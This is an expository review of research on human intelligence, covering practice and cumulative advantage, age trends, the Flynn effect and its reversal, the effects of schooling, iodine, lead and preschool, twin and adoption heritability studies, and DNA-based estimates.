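Heavy tails can also arise when early success makes further success more likely, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in a 2006 experiment. They let about 14,000 people download unfamiliar songs and divided most of them into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. Popular songs became much more popular in these groups than among the remaining participants, who saw no counts, and the most popular songs differed from group to group. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

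In science, too, small differences in ability or luck at the start of a career can grow into large differences in success. In 2018 Thijs Bol and colleagues compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above the funding cutoff with others who had scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as those who had narrowly missed.

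The psychologist Anders Ericsson put more weight on deliberate practice, meaning effortful training designed to correct weaknesses. In 1993 he and two colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for future music teachers. Each group had only ten people, and the students estimated their hours from memory. When Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study in 2019, the good violinists had practised at least as much as the best.

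In a 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues, practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These figures may overstate the effect of practice, because people who improve quickly have more reason to keep practising.

Ullén (2024) found that genetic differences in musical hearing were as large among people who had practised music a lot as among those who had practised less. If enough practice could make up for a lack of talent, these differences should have been smaller among those who had practised a lot. The 6,471 twins in the study reported their lifetime hours of practice and took a test of how well they heard differences between sounds. Scores varied less among those who had practised more, but only because the non-genetic differences shrank, so genetic differences made up a larger share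 of the variation. Practice could do more for playing, which the test didn't measure.

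## Separating the effects of age, schooling and year of birth

When psychologists test people of 20 and people of 70 on the same day, the older group does worse on most tasks. Ageing may be the reason, but the older group was also born fifty years earlier and many of them left school sooner, so they might have scored no better at 20. A comparison on one day can't separate the effect of age from that of year of birth.

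Retesting the same people as they grow older solves that problem but hides some of the decline, because practice raises later scores and those who drop out tend to be less healthy and less able than those who return. When scores are rising from one generation to the next, comparing people of different ages on one day therefore overstates the decline, while retesting understates it. The true curve probably lies between the two.

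### Fluid and crystallized ability over a lifetime

Cattell and Horn expected fluid intelligence to fall from early adulthood and crystallized intelligence to keep growing as people learned, which is roughly what happens. In the WAIS-5 norm sample, Winter and colleagues found that verbal comprehension was highest at ages 45 to 54, changed little until the early seventies and dropped sharply at 80. Processing speed fell steadily from the early twenties. Adjusting for education did not change the age at which verbal comprehension peaked.

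In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine combined older test norms with results from nearly 50,000 online volunteers. Mental speed was highest at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to drop at about 35. Skill at reading emotions from people's eyes peaked in the forties or fifties, and vocabulary was still rising in the sixties. However, they compared different people at each age, and the volunteers were self-selected.

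Studies that retest people also find that abilities peak at different ages, but they disagree about which ages. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak of executive function at 22, memory for events at 28 and working memory at 34. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled 14,389 adults from three cohorts, found that memory declined only after 50, while other abilities declined from the early thirties. The studies used different tests, some of them too easy to separate people at their best, so a peak age is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

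### Following the same adults

The American psychologist K. Warner Schaie began the Seattle Longitudinal Study in 1956. Every seven years he retested his participants and recruited new ones. The new participants had not taken the tests before, so comparing them with returning participants born in the same years showed how far practice and dropout distorted the results. When people of different ages were tested at the same time, average scores were lower at older ages from early adulthood onward. When the same people were retested, most abilities held steady or rose into middle age, and average losses before 60 were small, except in speed. The participants all belonged to one health plan in Washington State, so they may not be typical. Timothy Salthouse argued in 2009 that practice still hid much of the decline, and that some abilities start to decline in the twenties or thirties.

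In *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) studied a more representative sample of 3,263 people in Germany aged 16 to 65, who took tests of practical reading and arithmetic twice, about three and a half years apart. They estimated the yearly change at each age and joined these changes into one curve. When people of different ages in 25 countries are tested only once, scores start to fall by about age 30. On the joined curve, literacy rises until 46 and then falls slightly. Numeracy rises until 41 and then falls substantially, though not below its level in the early twenties.

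Joining many small changes also adds up their small errors. If practice raised second scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.014 a year, it would add 0.35 standard deviations to the curve between ages 40 and 65, enough to hide a real decline of that size. The method also assumes that people born in different years change at the same rate as they age.

Employed people who read and calculated more than the median, at work and at home, showed no average decline in skills up to age 65, while the others began to lose skills in their mid-thirties. This doesn't establish that reading more protects the mind, because people who read a lot differ in many other ways. The finding also depends heavily on a correction for regression to the mean. People who use their skills heavily score above average, and without the correction they seem to lose numeracy after 40. If the correction were too strong,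 it would show growth that hadn't happened.

### How well a score at eleven predicts one at ninety

Average scores can fall with age whether or not people keep their places relative to one another. In 1932, nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland took an intelligence test. Ian Deary and colleagues gave the same test to 101 of them at age 77. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63, or 0.73 after correction for range restriction. In a similar group retested at 90, the corrected correlation was 0.67.

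With a correlation of 0.73, someone who scored 130 at age 11 should expect to score about 122 at 77, with a 95% range of roughly 102 to 142. That is impressive stability over 66 years, but people's rankings can still change. In a later Scottish cohort, *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change* reports that changes in people's scores between 11 and 70 predicted their changes between 70 and 82.

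### The Flynn effect

Each generation in the twentieth century scored higher on old tests than the one before, so publishers had to keep raising the norms to hold the average at 100. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totalling almost four million people from 31 countries.

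| Ability | IQ points gained per year | Gap between people born 50 years apart, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 20.5 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 15 |
| Whole battery | 0.28 | 14 |
| Crystallized | 0.21 | 10.5 |

The last column gives an idea of how badly a one-day comparison of young and old can mislead, especially on fluid tests.

The rise was uneven. Scores on whole batteries gained 7.2 points per decade from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, 3.0 from 1947 to 1976 and 2.3 afterwards. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987. Gains were large in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands and smaller in Britain and the United States. In rural Kenya, children gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998. In the latest American figures, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman found a gain equivalent to only 1.2 points per decade between the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5.

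### Whether g has risen

Average IQ scores rose by about two standard deviations from 1909 to 2013. By today's norms, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, on the border of intellectual disability. Nobody believes the average person was that impaired, so something other than general intelligence must have changed.

A rise in g alone does not explain the gains in test scores, because it would have raised scores on every test in proportion to the test's g loading. A rise of half a standard deviation in g would raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.25 on one with a loading of 0.5. By Flynn's count, American children instead gained about 24 points on Similarities between 1947 and 2002 but only about 2 on Arithmetic. *To g or Not to g?*, a study of 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999, also found that gains on the subtests did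 not match their g loadings. Performance subtests, which use pictures and blocks, gained more than expected, and verbal subtests gained less.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested whether a rise in the underlying abilities could account for all the differences between generations in five sets of data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. It could not in any of them. The tests lacked measurement invariance, meaning that the same score did not represent the same ability in both generations. Pietschnig and Voracek likewise concluded that the gains were not in g, but they classed fluid tests as the least related to g, whereas many psychometricians would rank matrix puzzles, a type of fluid test, among the most related.

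People may have learned a way of thinking that raises their test scores. Flynn's favourite example was the question of what dogs and rabbits have in common. A child in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* found a similar pattern in tests where people continue a series of letters or words. Among people of the same age and total score, those born later did better on questions that required a more abstract comparison.

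A newer analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 changes in scores up to 2025. Scores changed by between −0.11 and +0.30 points a year, depending on the narrow ability, but the lack of invariance limits what can be concluded from these figures. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. This weakening may not be general, since it doesn't appear in data from the Austrian armed forces.

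### Falling scores in Norway

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found scores have started to fall in seven European countries. Norway has the best data, because nearly all young men there used to take the same test before military service. Average scores rose for men born from 1962 to 1975 and fell for those born later.

Some researchers blamed the fall on less able parents having more children, and others on immigration. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested these ideas by comparing brothers. Full brothers draw their genes from the same two parents, so there is no reason to expect a boy born in 1985 to have worse genes than his brother born in 1978. If a change in the mix of families had caused the decline, it would appear between families but not between brothers. The study found the rise, the turning point and the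 fall among brothers too.

In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) report that they first found a much smaller decline within families than between them. The two declines matched only after they adjusted for regression to the mean, changes in the disadvantage of younger brothers, and men with missing scores. Those adjustments seem reasonable, and low-scoring men did not have more children than others, so the genetic explanation looks very weak for Norway.

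But brothers also take the test in different years, so comparing them can't distinguish a change in ability from a change in how well the test works. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise came mainly from the figure matrices and the fall from the word and number tests. Neither reflected a change in the general factor. The test dates from 1954, and a synonym that was easy then may be obscure now. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports that the arithmetic part also switched to multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time scores began to fall. It advises caution with all the Nordic results, since the armed forces publish little about how well their tests work.

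An outdated test can't fully explain every fall in scores. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found that German students' scores for reasoning with figures fell on a test that worked the same way over the decade.

### What caused the rise

More schooling could explain the rise in test scores, since children stayed in school longer and adults gained more than children did. But it doesn't easily explain why fluid scores rose most, since schools mainly teach knowledge, or why infants' scores also rose.

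Pietschnig and Voracek also consider guessing, which can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Guessing has contributed to the gains in some countries, but Danish scores rose for decades on a test with up to 100 possible answers to each question, where guessing is nearly useless. Television and computers arrived too late to explain the fastest gains and were rare in rural Kenya, where scores also rose. Smaller families don't fit the evidence either, because since 1960 scores have risen more where birth rates were higher. Marriage between less closely related people could add at most about 3 points in 50 years.

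Better nutrition and less infectious disease are more plausible explanations, especially for poor countries and for the years around the world wars. Pietschnig and Voracek tested neither directly. They favour "life history speed", the idea that people in safer and healthier societies have fewer children and invest more in each. This idea combines schooling, nutrition, disease and family size, so it is hard to refute, because evidence for any one of them seems to support it. In the Dickens-Flynn model, small advantages can also grow when more able people create more demanding surroundings for one another.

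Probably several causes mattered, in different places and decades. Nobody has a well-tested explanation of why the gains slowed or reversed.

### What a year of school does to scores

People with more education score higher, but able people also stay in education longer. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers need differences in schooling that do not depend on ability.

School entry dates let researchers separate the effect of schooling from that of age. If the cutoff is 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts school a year before one born the next day. Researchers plot test scores against age within each school year, extend the lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them. In a 1989 Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

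School reforms also help separate these effects. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and districts made the change at different times. If such a reform gives one boy in five an extra year of school and this raises the district's average score by 0.7 points, those boys gain an average of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 points. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that the actual Norwegian estimate was 3.7 points.

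In a third kind of study, researchers test people in childhood and again as adults to see whether those who had more education score higher than their childhood results predict. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined results from all three kinds of study.

| Design | People | Average age at the later test | IQ points per year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
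| Adjusting for earlier scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| School reforms | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Entry cutoffs | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

The cutoff figure is the highest partly because many of those tests covered reading, arithmetic and other school subjects. On the tests that didn't, the effect was 3.8 points. Nobody had followed these children into adulthood. Reforms give the most trustworthy evidence, but only about people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible.

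The estimate of 1.2 points has a more serious problem. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that adjusting for an unreliable childhood score does not fully remove the original differences in ability, and what remains looks like an effect of education. This bias can be large. Suppose that education has no effect at all, both tests have a reliability of 0.8, and true ability is perfectly stable and correlates at 0.5 with years of education. If years of education have a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimated effect will still be about 0.7 points per year.

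Multiplying any of these figures by twelve could overstate the effect of twelve years of school, because the tenth year may add less than the first. It is also unclear whether schooling raises g or narrower skills, because most of the studies used single tests and could not separate the two. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this question in a Scottish cohort in 2015, and in their best model education raised particular test scores directly, not through g. Lessons might still improve reasoning by demanding a lot of working memory, or they might teach strategies that happen to help on tests.

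The gains seem to last. The estimates from reforms were no smaller at age 71 than at 18, but those that adjust for earlier scores fell from 2.2 points per year of education at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that education may lead people into more complex jobs, which help maintain the benefit.

### Iodine and lead

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, and a fetus needs that hormone for its brain to develop. In the 1960s Peter Pharoah and colleagues injected women in Papua New Guinea with either iodised oil or salt water. Among children born afterwards, 26 of 534 in the salt water group had cretinism, a severe disability caused by lack of iodine, compared with 7 of 498 in the iodised oil group. In six of those seven cases, the mother was already pregnant when she had the injection.

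Milder shortages matter less, or at least are harder to study. A trial published in 2017 gave iodine or a placebo to 832 mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, and the two groups' children did equally well on tests at five or six. But James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that iodised salt, which companies began to sell in the United States in 1924, led to a gain of about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over the country, this would explain roughly a decade of the Flynn effect. They had to infer the gain from which wartime recruits the army sent to its air forces, which took men with higher scores.

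Lead damages the developing brain, and the first small amounts seem to do the most harm per unit. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and an increase from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9. By that estimate, the fall in American children's average blood lead from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 2 would have raised their average IQ by about 5 points. That fall can't explain the earlier gains in IQ, because scores were already rising while leaded petrol was spreading. Removing lead from the blood after exposure doesn't help. In a trial with 780 children, a drug lowered their lead levels but did not raise their scores.

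### Early education and fadeout

The Perry Preschool trial in Michigan, which began in 1962, assigned 123 poor black children to a preschool programme or a comparison group. At age five, the children who had attended preschool were about 12 IQ points ahead, but by ten the difference had disappeared. Psychologists call this fadeout, and it is the usual result. In 2015, John Protzko combined 39 randomised trials involving 7,584 children and found that fadeout happened mainly because the treated children fell back, not because the others caught up.

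The Abecedarian project in North Carolina is the best-known exception. It gave infants full-time care from about four months until they started school, and at 21 they still scored between four and five points higher than the control group. That figure is imprecise because the project began with only 111 children. But in a later trial of 2,990 children in Tennessee, those who had won a preschool place were doing worse on school tests by the sixth grade than those who had not.

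Fadeout may occur because abilities depend on continuing support, so a child's scores drift back once an unusually stimulating environment ends. The programmes may also have taught children to answer the particular kinds of questions used in tests for four-year-olds. Under either explanation, the children could still have benefited in other ways. By age 40, 36% of the Perry children had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the comparison group, although the two groups had had the same IQ scores since primary school.

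## Estimating heritability from twins, adoptees and families

Schooling, iodine and lead can all change test scores, but researchers have mostly tried to estimate how much of the ordinary variation between people is due to their surroundings, and how much to their genes, by comparing relatives. Identical twins are genetically more alike than fraternal twins, though both kinds usually share a home. Adoptive relatives share a home but are hardly more alike genetically than strangers.

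### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. The variance of IQ scores is 225. If heritability is 60%, 135 of that is associated with genetic differences and 90 with everything else, including measurement error.

A heritability of 60% describes a population, not a person, so it doesn't mean that genes supply 72 points of an IQ of 120. It also doesn't mean that scores are hard to change. Height is more heritable than IQ, yet South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. Even if the heritability of IQ is 60%, surroundings one standard deviation better than average add about 9 points.

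Heritability is also a poor guide to how much a trait depends on genes. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, so most differences in finger number come from accidents, and heritability is low. Genes can also affect a trait simply because other people treat carriers differently. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that kept red-haired children out of school. Illiteracy there would be heritable, but letting those children attend school would remedy it.

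Heritability changes with circumstances. If a country halved the environmental variance by making homes and schools more alike, heritability would rise from 60% to 75% (a genetic variance of 135 out of a total of 180), even though no one's genes had changed. Heritability within groups also doesn't show why their averages differ.

### The twin method

Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation between people, like any other siblings. The method divides the variance in scores into three parts: genes (A), shared environment (C), which is everything except genes that makes people raised in the same family alike, and the rest (E). If identical twins correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins at 0.50, then

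A + C = 0.80 and ½A + C = 0.50

Subtracting one equation from the other gives ½A = 0.30, so genes account for 60% of the variance and the shared environment for 20%. The other 20% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as an illness, a different teacher or measurement error. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, measurement error accounts for half of that 20%.

*The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly from childhood* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2010) cites older average correlations of 0.86 for identical twins, from 34 studies, and 0.60 for fraternal twins, from 41 studies. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 52%.

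### What happens when the assumptions fail

Fraternal twins share half of the relevant genetic variation only if their parents are genetically no more alike than strangers. But people tend to choose partners of similar ability (assortative mating), so a child often gets similar variants from both parents, and fraternal twins share more than half. If they share 0.6, the difference of 0.30 between the correlations equals 0.4A, so genes account for 75% of the variance. A correlation of about 0.27 between partners' IQs, sustained for generations, would be enough to raise the share to 0.6, and most estimates are at least that high.

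The other main assumption is that growing up together makes fraternal twins as alike as it makes identical twins. Parents dress identical twins alike more often than fraternal twins, and identical twins spend more time together. If this extra similarity of treatment adds 0.10 to the correlation between identical twins, genes account for only 40% of the variance.

| Assumptions | Genes | Shared environment | Extra similarity of treatment | Other |
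|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Fraternal twins share 0.6 | 75% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Similar treatment adds 0.10 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both of these | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

More similar treatment of identical twins matters only if it affects their scores. In 2013 Dalton Conley and colleagues tested this in three datasets by studying twins whose families were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. The results, which covered a range of traits, largely supported the standard assumption. People might also treat identical twins alike because they look alike. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Bouchard, 2023) cites research in which unrelated people who looked alike did not have similar personalities, though the research did not test their IQs.

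The formula also assumes that the effects of genes add up. If some variants matter only in combination, fraternal twins will share fewer of those effects, and the formula will overstate the genetic share. Assortative mating therefore biases the estimate down, while gene combinations and the more similar treatment of identical twins bias it up. Nobody knows the net error exactly, and methods that use DNA directly give lower figures.

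### Why heritability rises with age

Haworth's group combined six twin studies from four countries, with 11,000 pairs in total.

| Average age | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 41% | 33% |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 55% | 18% |
| 17 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 66% | 16% |

Heritability rose with age, although many people would expect it to fall as children accumulate experiences. The age groups contained different twins, who had taken different tests, but studies that retest the same children also find a rise. *Genetics and intelligence differences* puts heritability at about 20% in infancy and 60% in adulthood. It may reach 80% in later adulthood and then fall after age 80.

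Heritability could rise with age in two ways. New genetic influences might appear as the brain matures or as children meet new demands, or early genetic differences might have growing effects. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, call these innovation and amplification. They pooled data on 11,500 pairs of twins and siblings tested at least twice between six months and 18 years. To distinguish the two, they looked at how well one twin's early score predicted the other twin's later score. If the prediction is better in identical pairs than in other pairs, some of the same genetic influences affected scores at both ages.

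In early childhood, most of the rise in heritability came from new genetic influences. These stopped appearing by about age eight, and the later rise came from amplification of existing ones. Briley and Tucker-Drob's main analysis estimated amplification very imprecisely, and the trend became clear only when they left out one very large British study or stopped weighting the estimates by their precision. They could also usually measure only the proportions of variance, not the amounts, so part of the rise might reflect shrinking differences in environment.

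Haworth and colleagues think amplification happens because children increasingly choose their own experiences. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more, makes friends who read and takes harder courses, all of which improves their test scores. The twin method counts this improvement as genetic, even though much of it came from books and teachers.

However, *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* finds that heritability rises with age for g but falls on average for the narrower abilities that make it up. If children's choices amplify genetic differences, it isn't obvious why they would do so only for what the abilities have in common.

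### Twins reared apart

If identical twins grow up in unrelated homes, only their genes should make them alike, so the correlation between their scores is an estimate of heritability. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues at the University of Minnesota began looking for such twins in 1979. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reported that about 70% of the variance in IQ was associated with genetic variation. On the Wechsler scale, the correlation was 0.69 for identical twins reared apart and 0.88 for those reared together. On a combination of Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test, it was 0.78 for twins reared apart and 0.76 for those reared together.

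"Reared apart" is a loose description. The Minnesota twins had spent an average of five months together before they were separated and about two years in contact over their lives, with contact ranging from one week to more than 23 years. Earlier studies used the term even more loosely. Joseph (2022) reports in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ Study* that three-quarters of the 75 pairs in three of these studies had been in contact while growing up, and that in more than half, a relative had raised at least one of the twins. The mathematician David Bessis adds in *Twins reared apart do not exist* that the twins shared a womb, that whatever led to the adoption, such as a mother's illness, often affected both of them, and that adoptive homes are more alike than homes in general.

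Bouchard replies that contact doesn't explain the similarity. In the earlier studies, the correlation was 0.76 for the 39 most fully separated pairs and 0.75 for all 82 pairs. He also cites evidence that conditions before birth often make identical twins less alike, for example when one gets a better blood supply.

Joseph's most serious complaint is that the 1990 paper left out the fraternal twins, whom Bouchard's team had recruited as a control group. Any similarity caused by the womb, the adoption or the choice of homes should appear in fraternal pairs too. According to Bouchard, the team had only 30 such pairs, and the paper's purpose was to replicate earlier work on identical twins. In figures published later, scores on the Wechsler scale correlated at 0.62 for 74 identical pairs and 0.50 for 52 fraternal pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Joseph concludes that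 the study found no evidence of genetic influence.

That conclusion is misleading because the study was too small to settle the matter. Doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal twins' correlations gives a heritability of 24%, but the margin of error runs from zero to more than 70%. The fraternal twins' correlation of 0.50 does undermine the claim that the identical twins' correlation measures heritability directly, since genes alone would probably produce a lower figure. A Swedish study published in 1992 provides better evidence because it included both kinds of twins, reared apart and together. It estimated heritability at 81% and found no effect of shared environment.

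### Separated twins with different schooling

Horvath and Fabricant (2025), in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*, collected all 87 published pairs with individual scores and a life history. Petrova (2025), in *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*, explains that they rated how much each pair's education differed in curriculum, teaching and length.

| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ difference | Correlation |
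|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 |
| Very dissimilar | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 |

The gap of 15 points is close to the 17 points between two strangers. But it comes from only ten pairs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.9. The middle row's average difference of 12.1 points is also too large for its correlation of 0.80, which goes with a difference of about 7.6 points when scores have an ordinary spread. A difference of 12.1 would require a standard deviation of about 24, so either these were not typical people or the tests were not comparable. A twin who did better for some other reason may also have stayed in school longer.

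Still, the direction of the result fits the evidence from school reforms that education raises scores. It is also compatible with high heritability. If most separated twins had similar schooling, differences in schooling would contribute little to the variance in scores, even if they had a large effect on the few pairs whose schooling differed.

### What adoption does to averages and rankings

A correlation between two groups' scores does not depend on the groups' averages. If three women with IQs of 80, 90 and 100 each had a child adopted by another family, and the children scored 100, 105 and 110 respectively, the children's average IQ would be 15 points higher than their mothers', yet the correlation between mothers and children would be exactly 1.

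Real adoption studies show a weaker version of this pattern. In 1949 Marie Skodak and Harold Skeels reported on children in Iowa who were adopted as babies. In the 63 cases where they had the biological mother's IQ, the mothers averaged 86 and the children 106. Regression to the mean accounts for part of the gap, since with a heritability of 60% the children would have averaged 92 to 96 in ordinary homes, depending on their fathers' IQs. Even so, the children's scores correlated at about 0.4 with their biological mothers' scores and hardly at all with their adoptive parents' education.

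Comparing brothers raised apart gives a cleaner estimate of the gain from adoption. Swedish researchers used military records to find 436 families in which the biological parents had raised one brother and adoptive parents had raised another. At 18 to 20, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher. Each extra step on a five-step scale of the rearing parents' education was associated with 1.7 more points.

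Children who start out worse off can gain more from adoption. In 1999 Michel Duyme and colleagues traced 65 neglected or abused French children who had scored below 86 on IQ tests before being adopted at age four to six. By adolescence they had gained an average of 8 points in working-class homes and 19.5 in the most prosperous ones. Those who had scored higher before adoption still tended to score higher afterwards.

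The IQ correlation between unrelated children raised together is a direct estimate of the effect of the shared environment. It is about 0.26 in childhood but only 0.04 in adulthood, although one of the five adult studies found 0.19. Adoption can raise scores even though adoptive siblings end up hardly more alike than strangers. Agencies turn away the worst homes, and a benefit that nearly every adoptive home provides raises the average without making one family's children different from another's. Bouchard cites two studies that found this narrow range of homes to be only a minor problem for such estimates, though neither could include the homes that agencies reject.

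### The Dickens-Flynn model

High heritability seems hard to reconcile with the Flynn effect. If heritability is 75%, the environment accounts for a quarter of the variance, and a one standard deviation improvement in environment raises IQ by 7.5 points. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points in 30 years. To produce that gain, the average environment would have had to improve by 2.7 standard deviations, and an average home in 1982 would have had to be better than 99.6% of homes in 1952.

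The economist William Dickens and James Flynn proposed a solution in 2001. They argued that ability and environment reinforce each other. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys basketball more, practises more, makes the school team and gets professional coaching, so a small genetic advantage becomes a large difference in skill.

A simplified version shows why this makes genes look so powerful. Each year, a person's score relative to the average equals a fixed genetic advantage, plus half of last year's score, plus that year's luck. The effect of a 1-point genetic advantage grows from 1 point to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually 2, because the advantage is added again every year. The effect of one year's luck fades from 1 point to 0.5 and then 0.25. If genetic advantages and yearly luck vary equally, heritability is 50% in the first year, 64% in the second and 75% in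 the long run.

A lasting improvement in everyone's surroundings is also doubled, because it too acts every year. Dickens and Flynn added a social multiplier, in which each person's gain improves the surroundings of others, because people also learn from those around them. Modest changes in society could therefore cause large gains in average scores even when heritability is high.

The model also fits rising heritability and the fadeout of preschool gains, but Dickens and Flynn built it to explain known facts, and nobody has measured the multipliers well. In 2002 David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected that if the model were right, the spread of scores should have grown with the average, but it had not. Dickens and Flynn rejected the objection in a reply. The model does at least prove that large environmental effects and high heritability are compatible.

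### Social class and cultural change

If children amplify their genetic differences by choosing experiences, heritability should be lower where they have fewer experiences to choose from. Tucker-Drob, Briley and Harden (2013) therefore predict that genetic influence increases with opportunity as well as with age. In 2003 Eric Turkheimer and colleagues reported an example in seven-year-old American twins, with heritability close to zero in the poorest families and high in the richest.

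Later studies disagreed. Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates combined them in *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence* and found an effect in the United States, but in other countries it was absent or reversed. The American effect was much smaller than Turkheimer's. If genes contribute 40% of the variance at the average social position, they would contribute about 32% one standard deviation below it and 49% one above. In Genetics Human Agency's *The Tucker-Drob Bates Meta-analysis*, Turkheimer admits some attachment to the finding and reads the meta-analysis as broadly supportive, while others took it as a refutation. In 2017, David Figlio and colleagues published a larger study of Florida twins and siblings, which found no such effect in school test scores. The near-zero heritability reported in 2003 was probably a fluke of a small sample,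 and a weak American effect remains possible.

Changes over time give better evidence that heritability depends on society. Andrew Heath and colleagues found in 1985 that among Norwegian men born before 1940, genes accounted for about 40% of the variance in years of education, and family background for nearly half. Among men born later, who grew up as education became more widely available, genes accounted for around 70% and family background for about 10%. Women showed no such change.

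A new cultural practice can raise or lower heritability. When only some families can send their children to school, schooling adds to the environmental differences in reading, and heritability falls. Once every child goes, those differences shrink and heritability rises. Universal schooling may be why literacy and numeracy are already about 65% heritable early in primary school, when g is still less than 40% heritable. Nearly all twin and adoption studies come from rich countries with universal schooling, and few participants grew up in severe poverty or with illiterate parents. Heritability could be quite different in places where many children do.

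## Estimating genetic influence from DNA

Researchers can now measure DNA directly in hundreds of thousands of people, so they no longer have to rely on twins and adoptees to estimate the heritability of intelligence. Estimates from DNA have mostly been lower than those from twins, and researchers disagree about why.

### Genome-wide association studies

Any two people have the same DNA at about 99.9% of positions. A place where people commonly differ by a single letter is called a SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism). People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person can carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant.

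A genome-wide association study tests these variants one at a time. Researchers use a cheap chip to read several hundred thousand SNPs in each participant. They can infer millions more because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. For each variant, they fit a line relating the number of copies a person carries to an outcome such as years of education, adjusting for age, sex and broad ancestry. The slope is the estimated effect of one copy. The tests are equivalent to about a million independent ones, so researchers accept a result only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

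A test this strict requires very large samples. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in the population, and each copy adds 0.3 IQ points. The number of copies a person carries has a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the variant contributes 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 to an IQ variance of 225, or 0.02%. A study would need about 200,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Earlier researchers had tested a few candidate genes in much smaller samples, and their findings generally failed to replicate.

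The largest studies are about education, because most medical surveys record it and few include an intelligence test. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues analysed about 3 million people and found 3,952 genetic variants associated with years of education.

### Polygenic scores

To calculate a person's polygenic score, researchers multiply the number of copies the person carries of each variant by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results. If three variants have effects of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, a person carrying 2, 1 and 0 copies of them would score 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. Real scores often use about a million variants, most of which fall far short of the statistical threshold for linking an individual variant to the trait.

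Okbay's score explained 12% to 16% of the variance in years of education. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* gives the usual figure for cognitive ability in adults as about 9%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. Among people two standard deviations above the mean on such a score, about 95% would have an IQ between 81 and 137.

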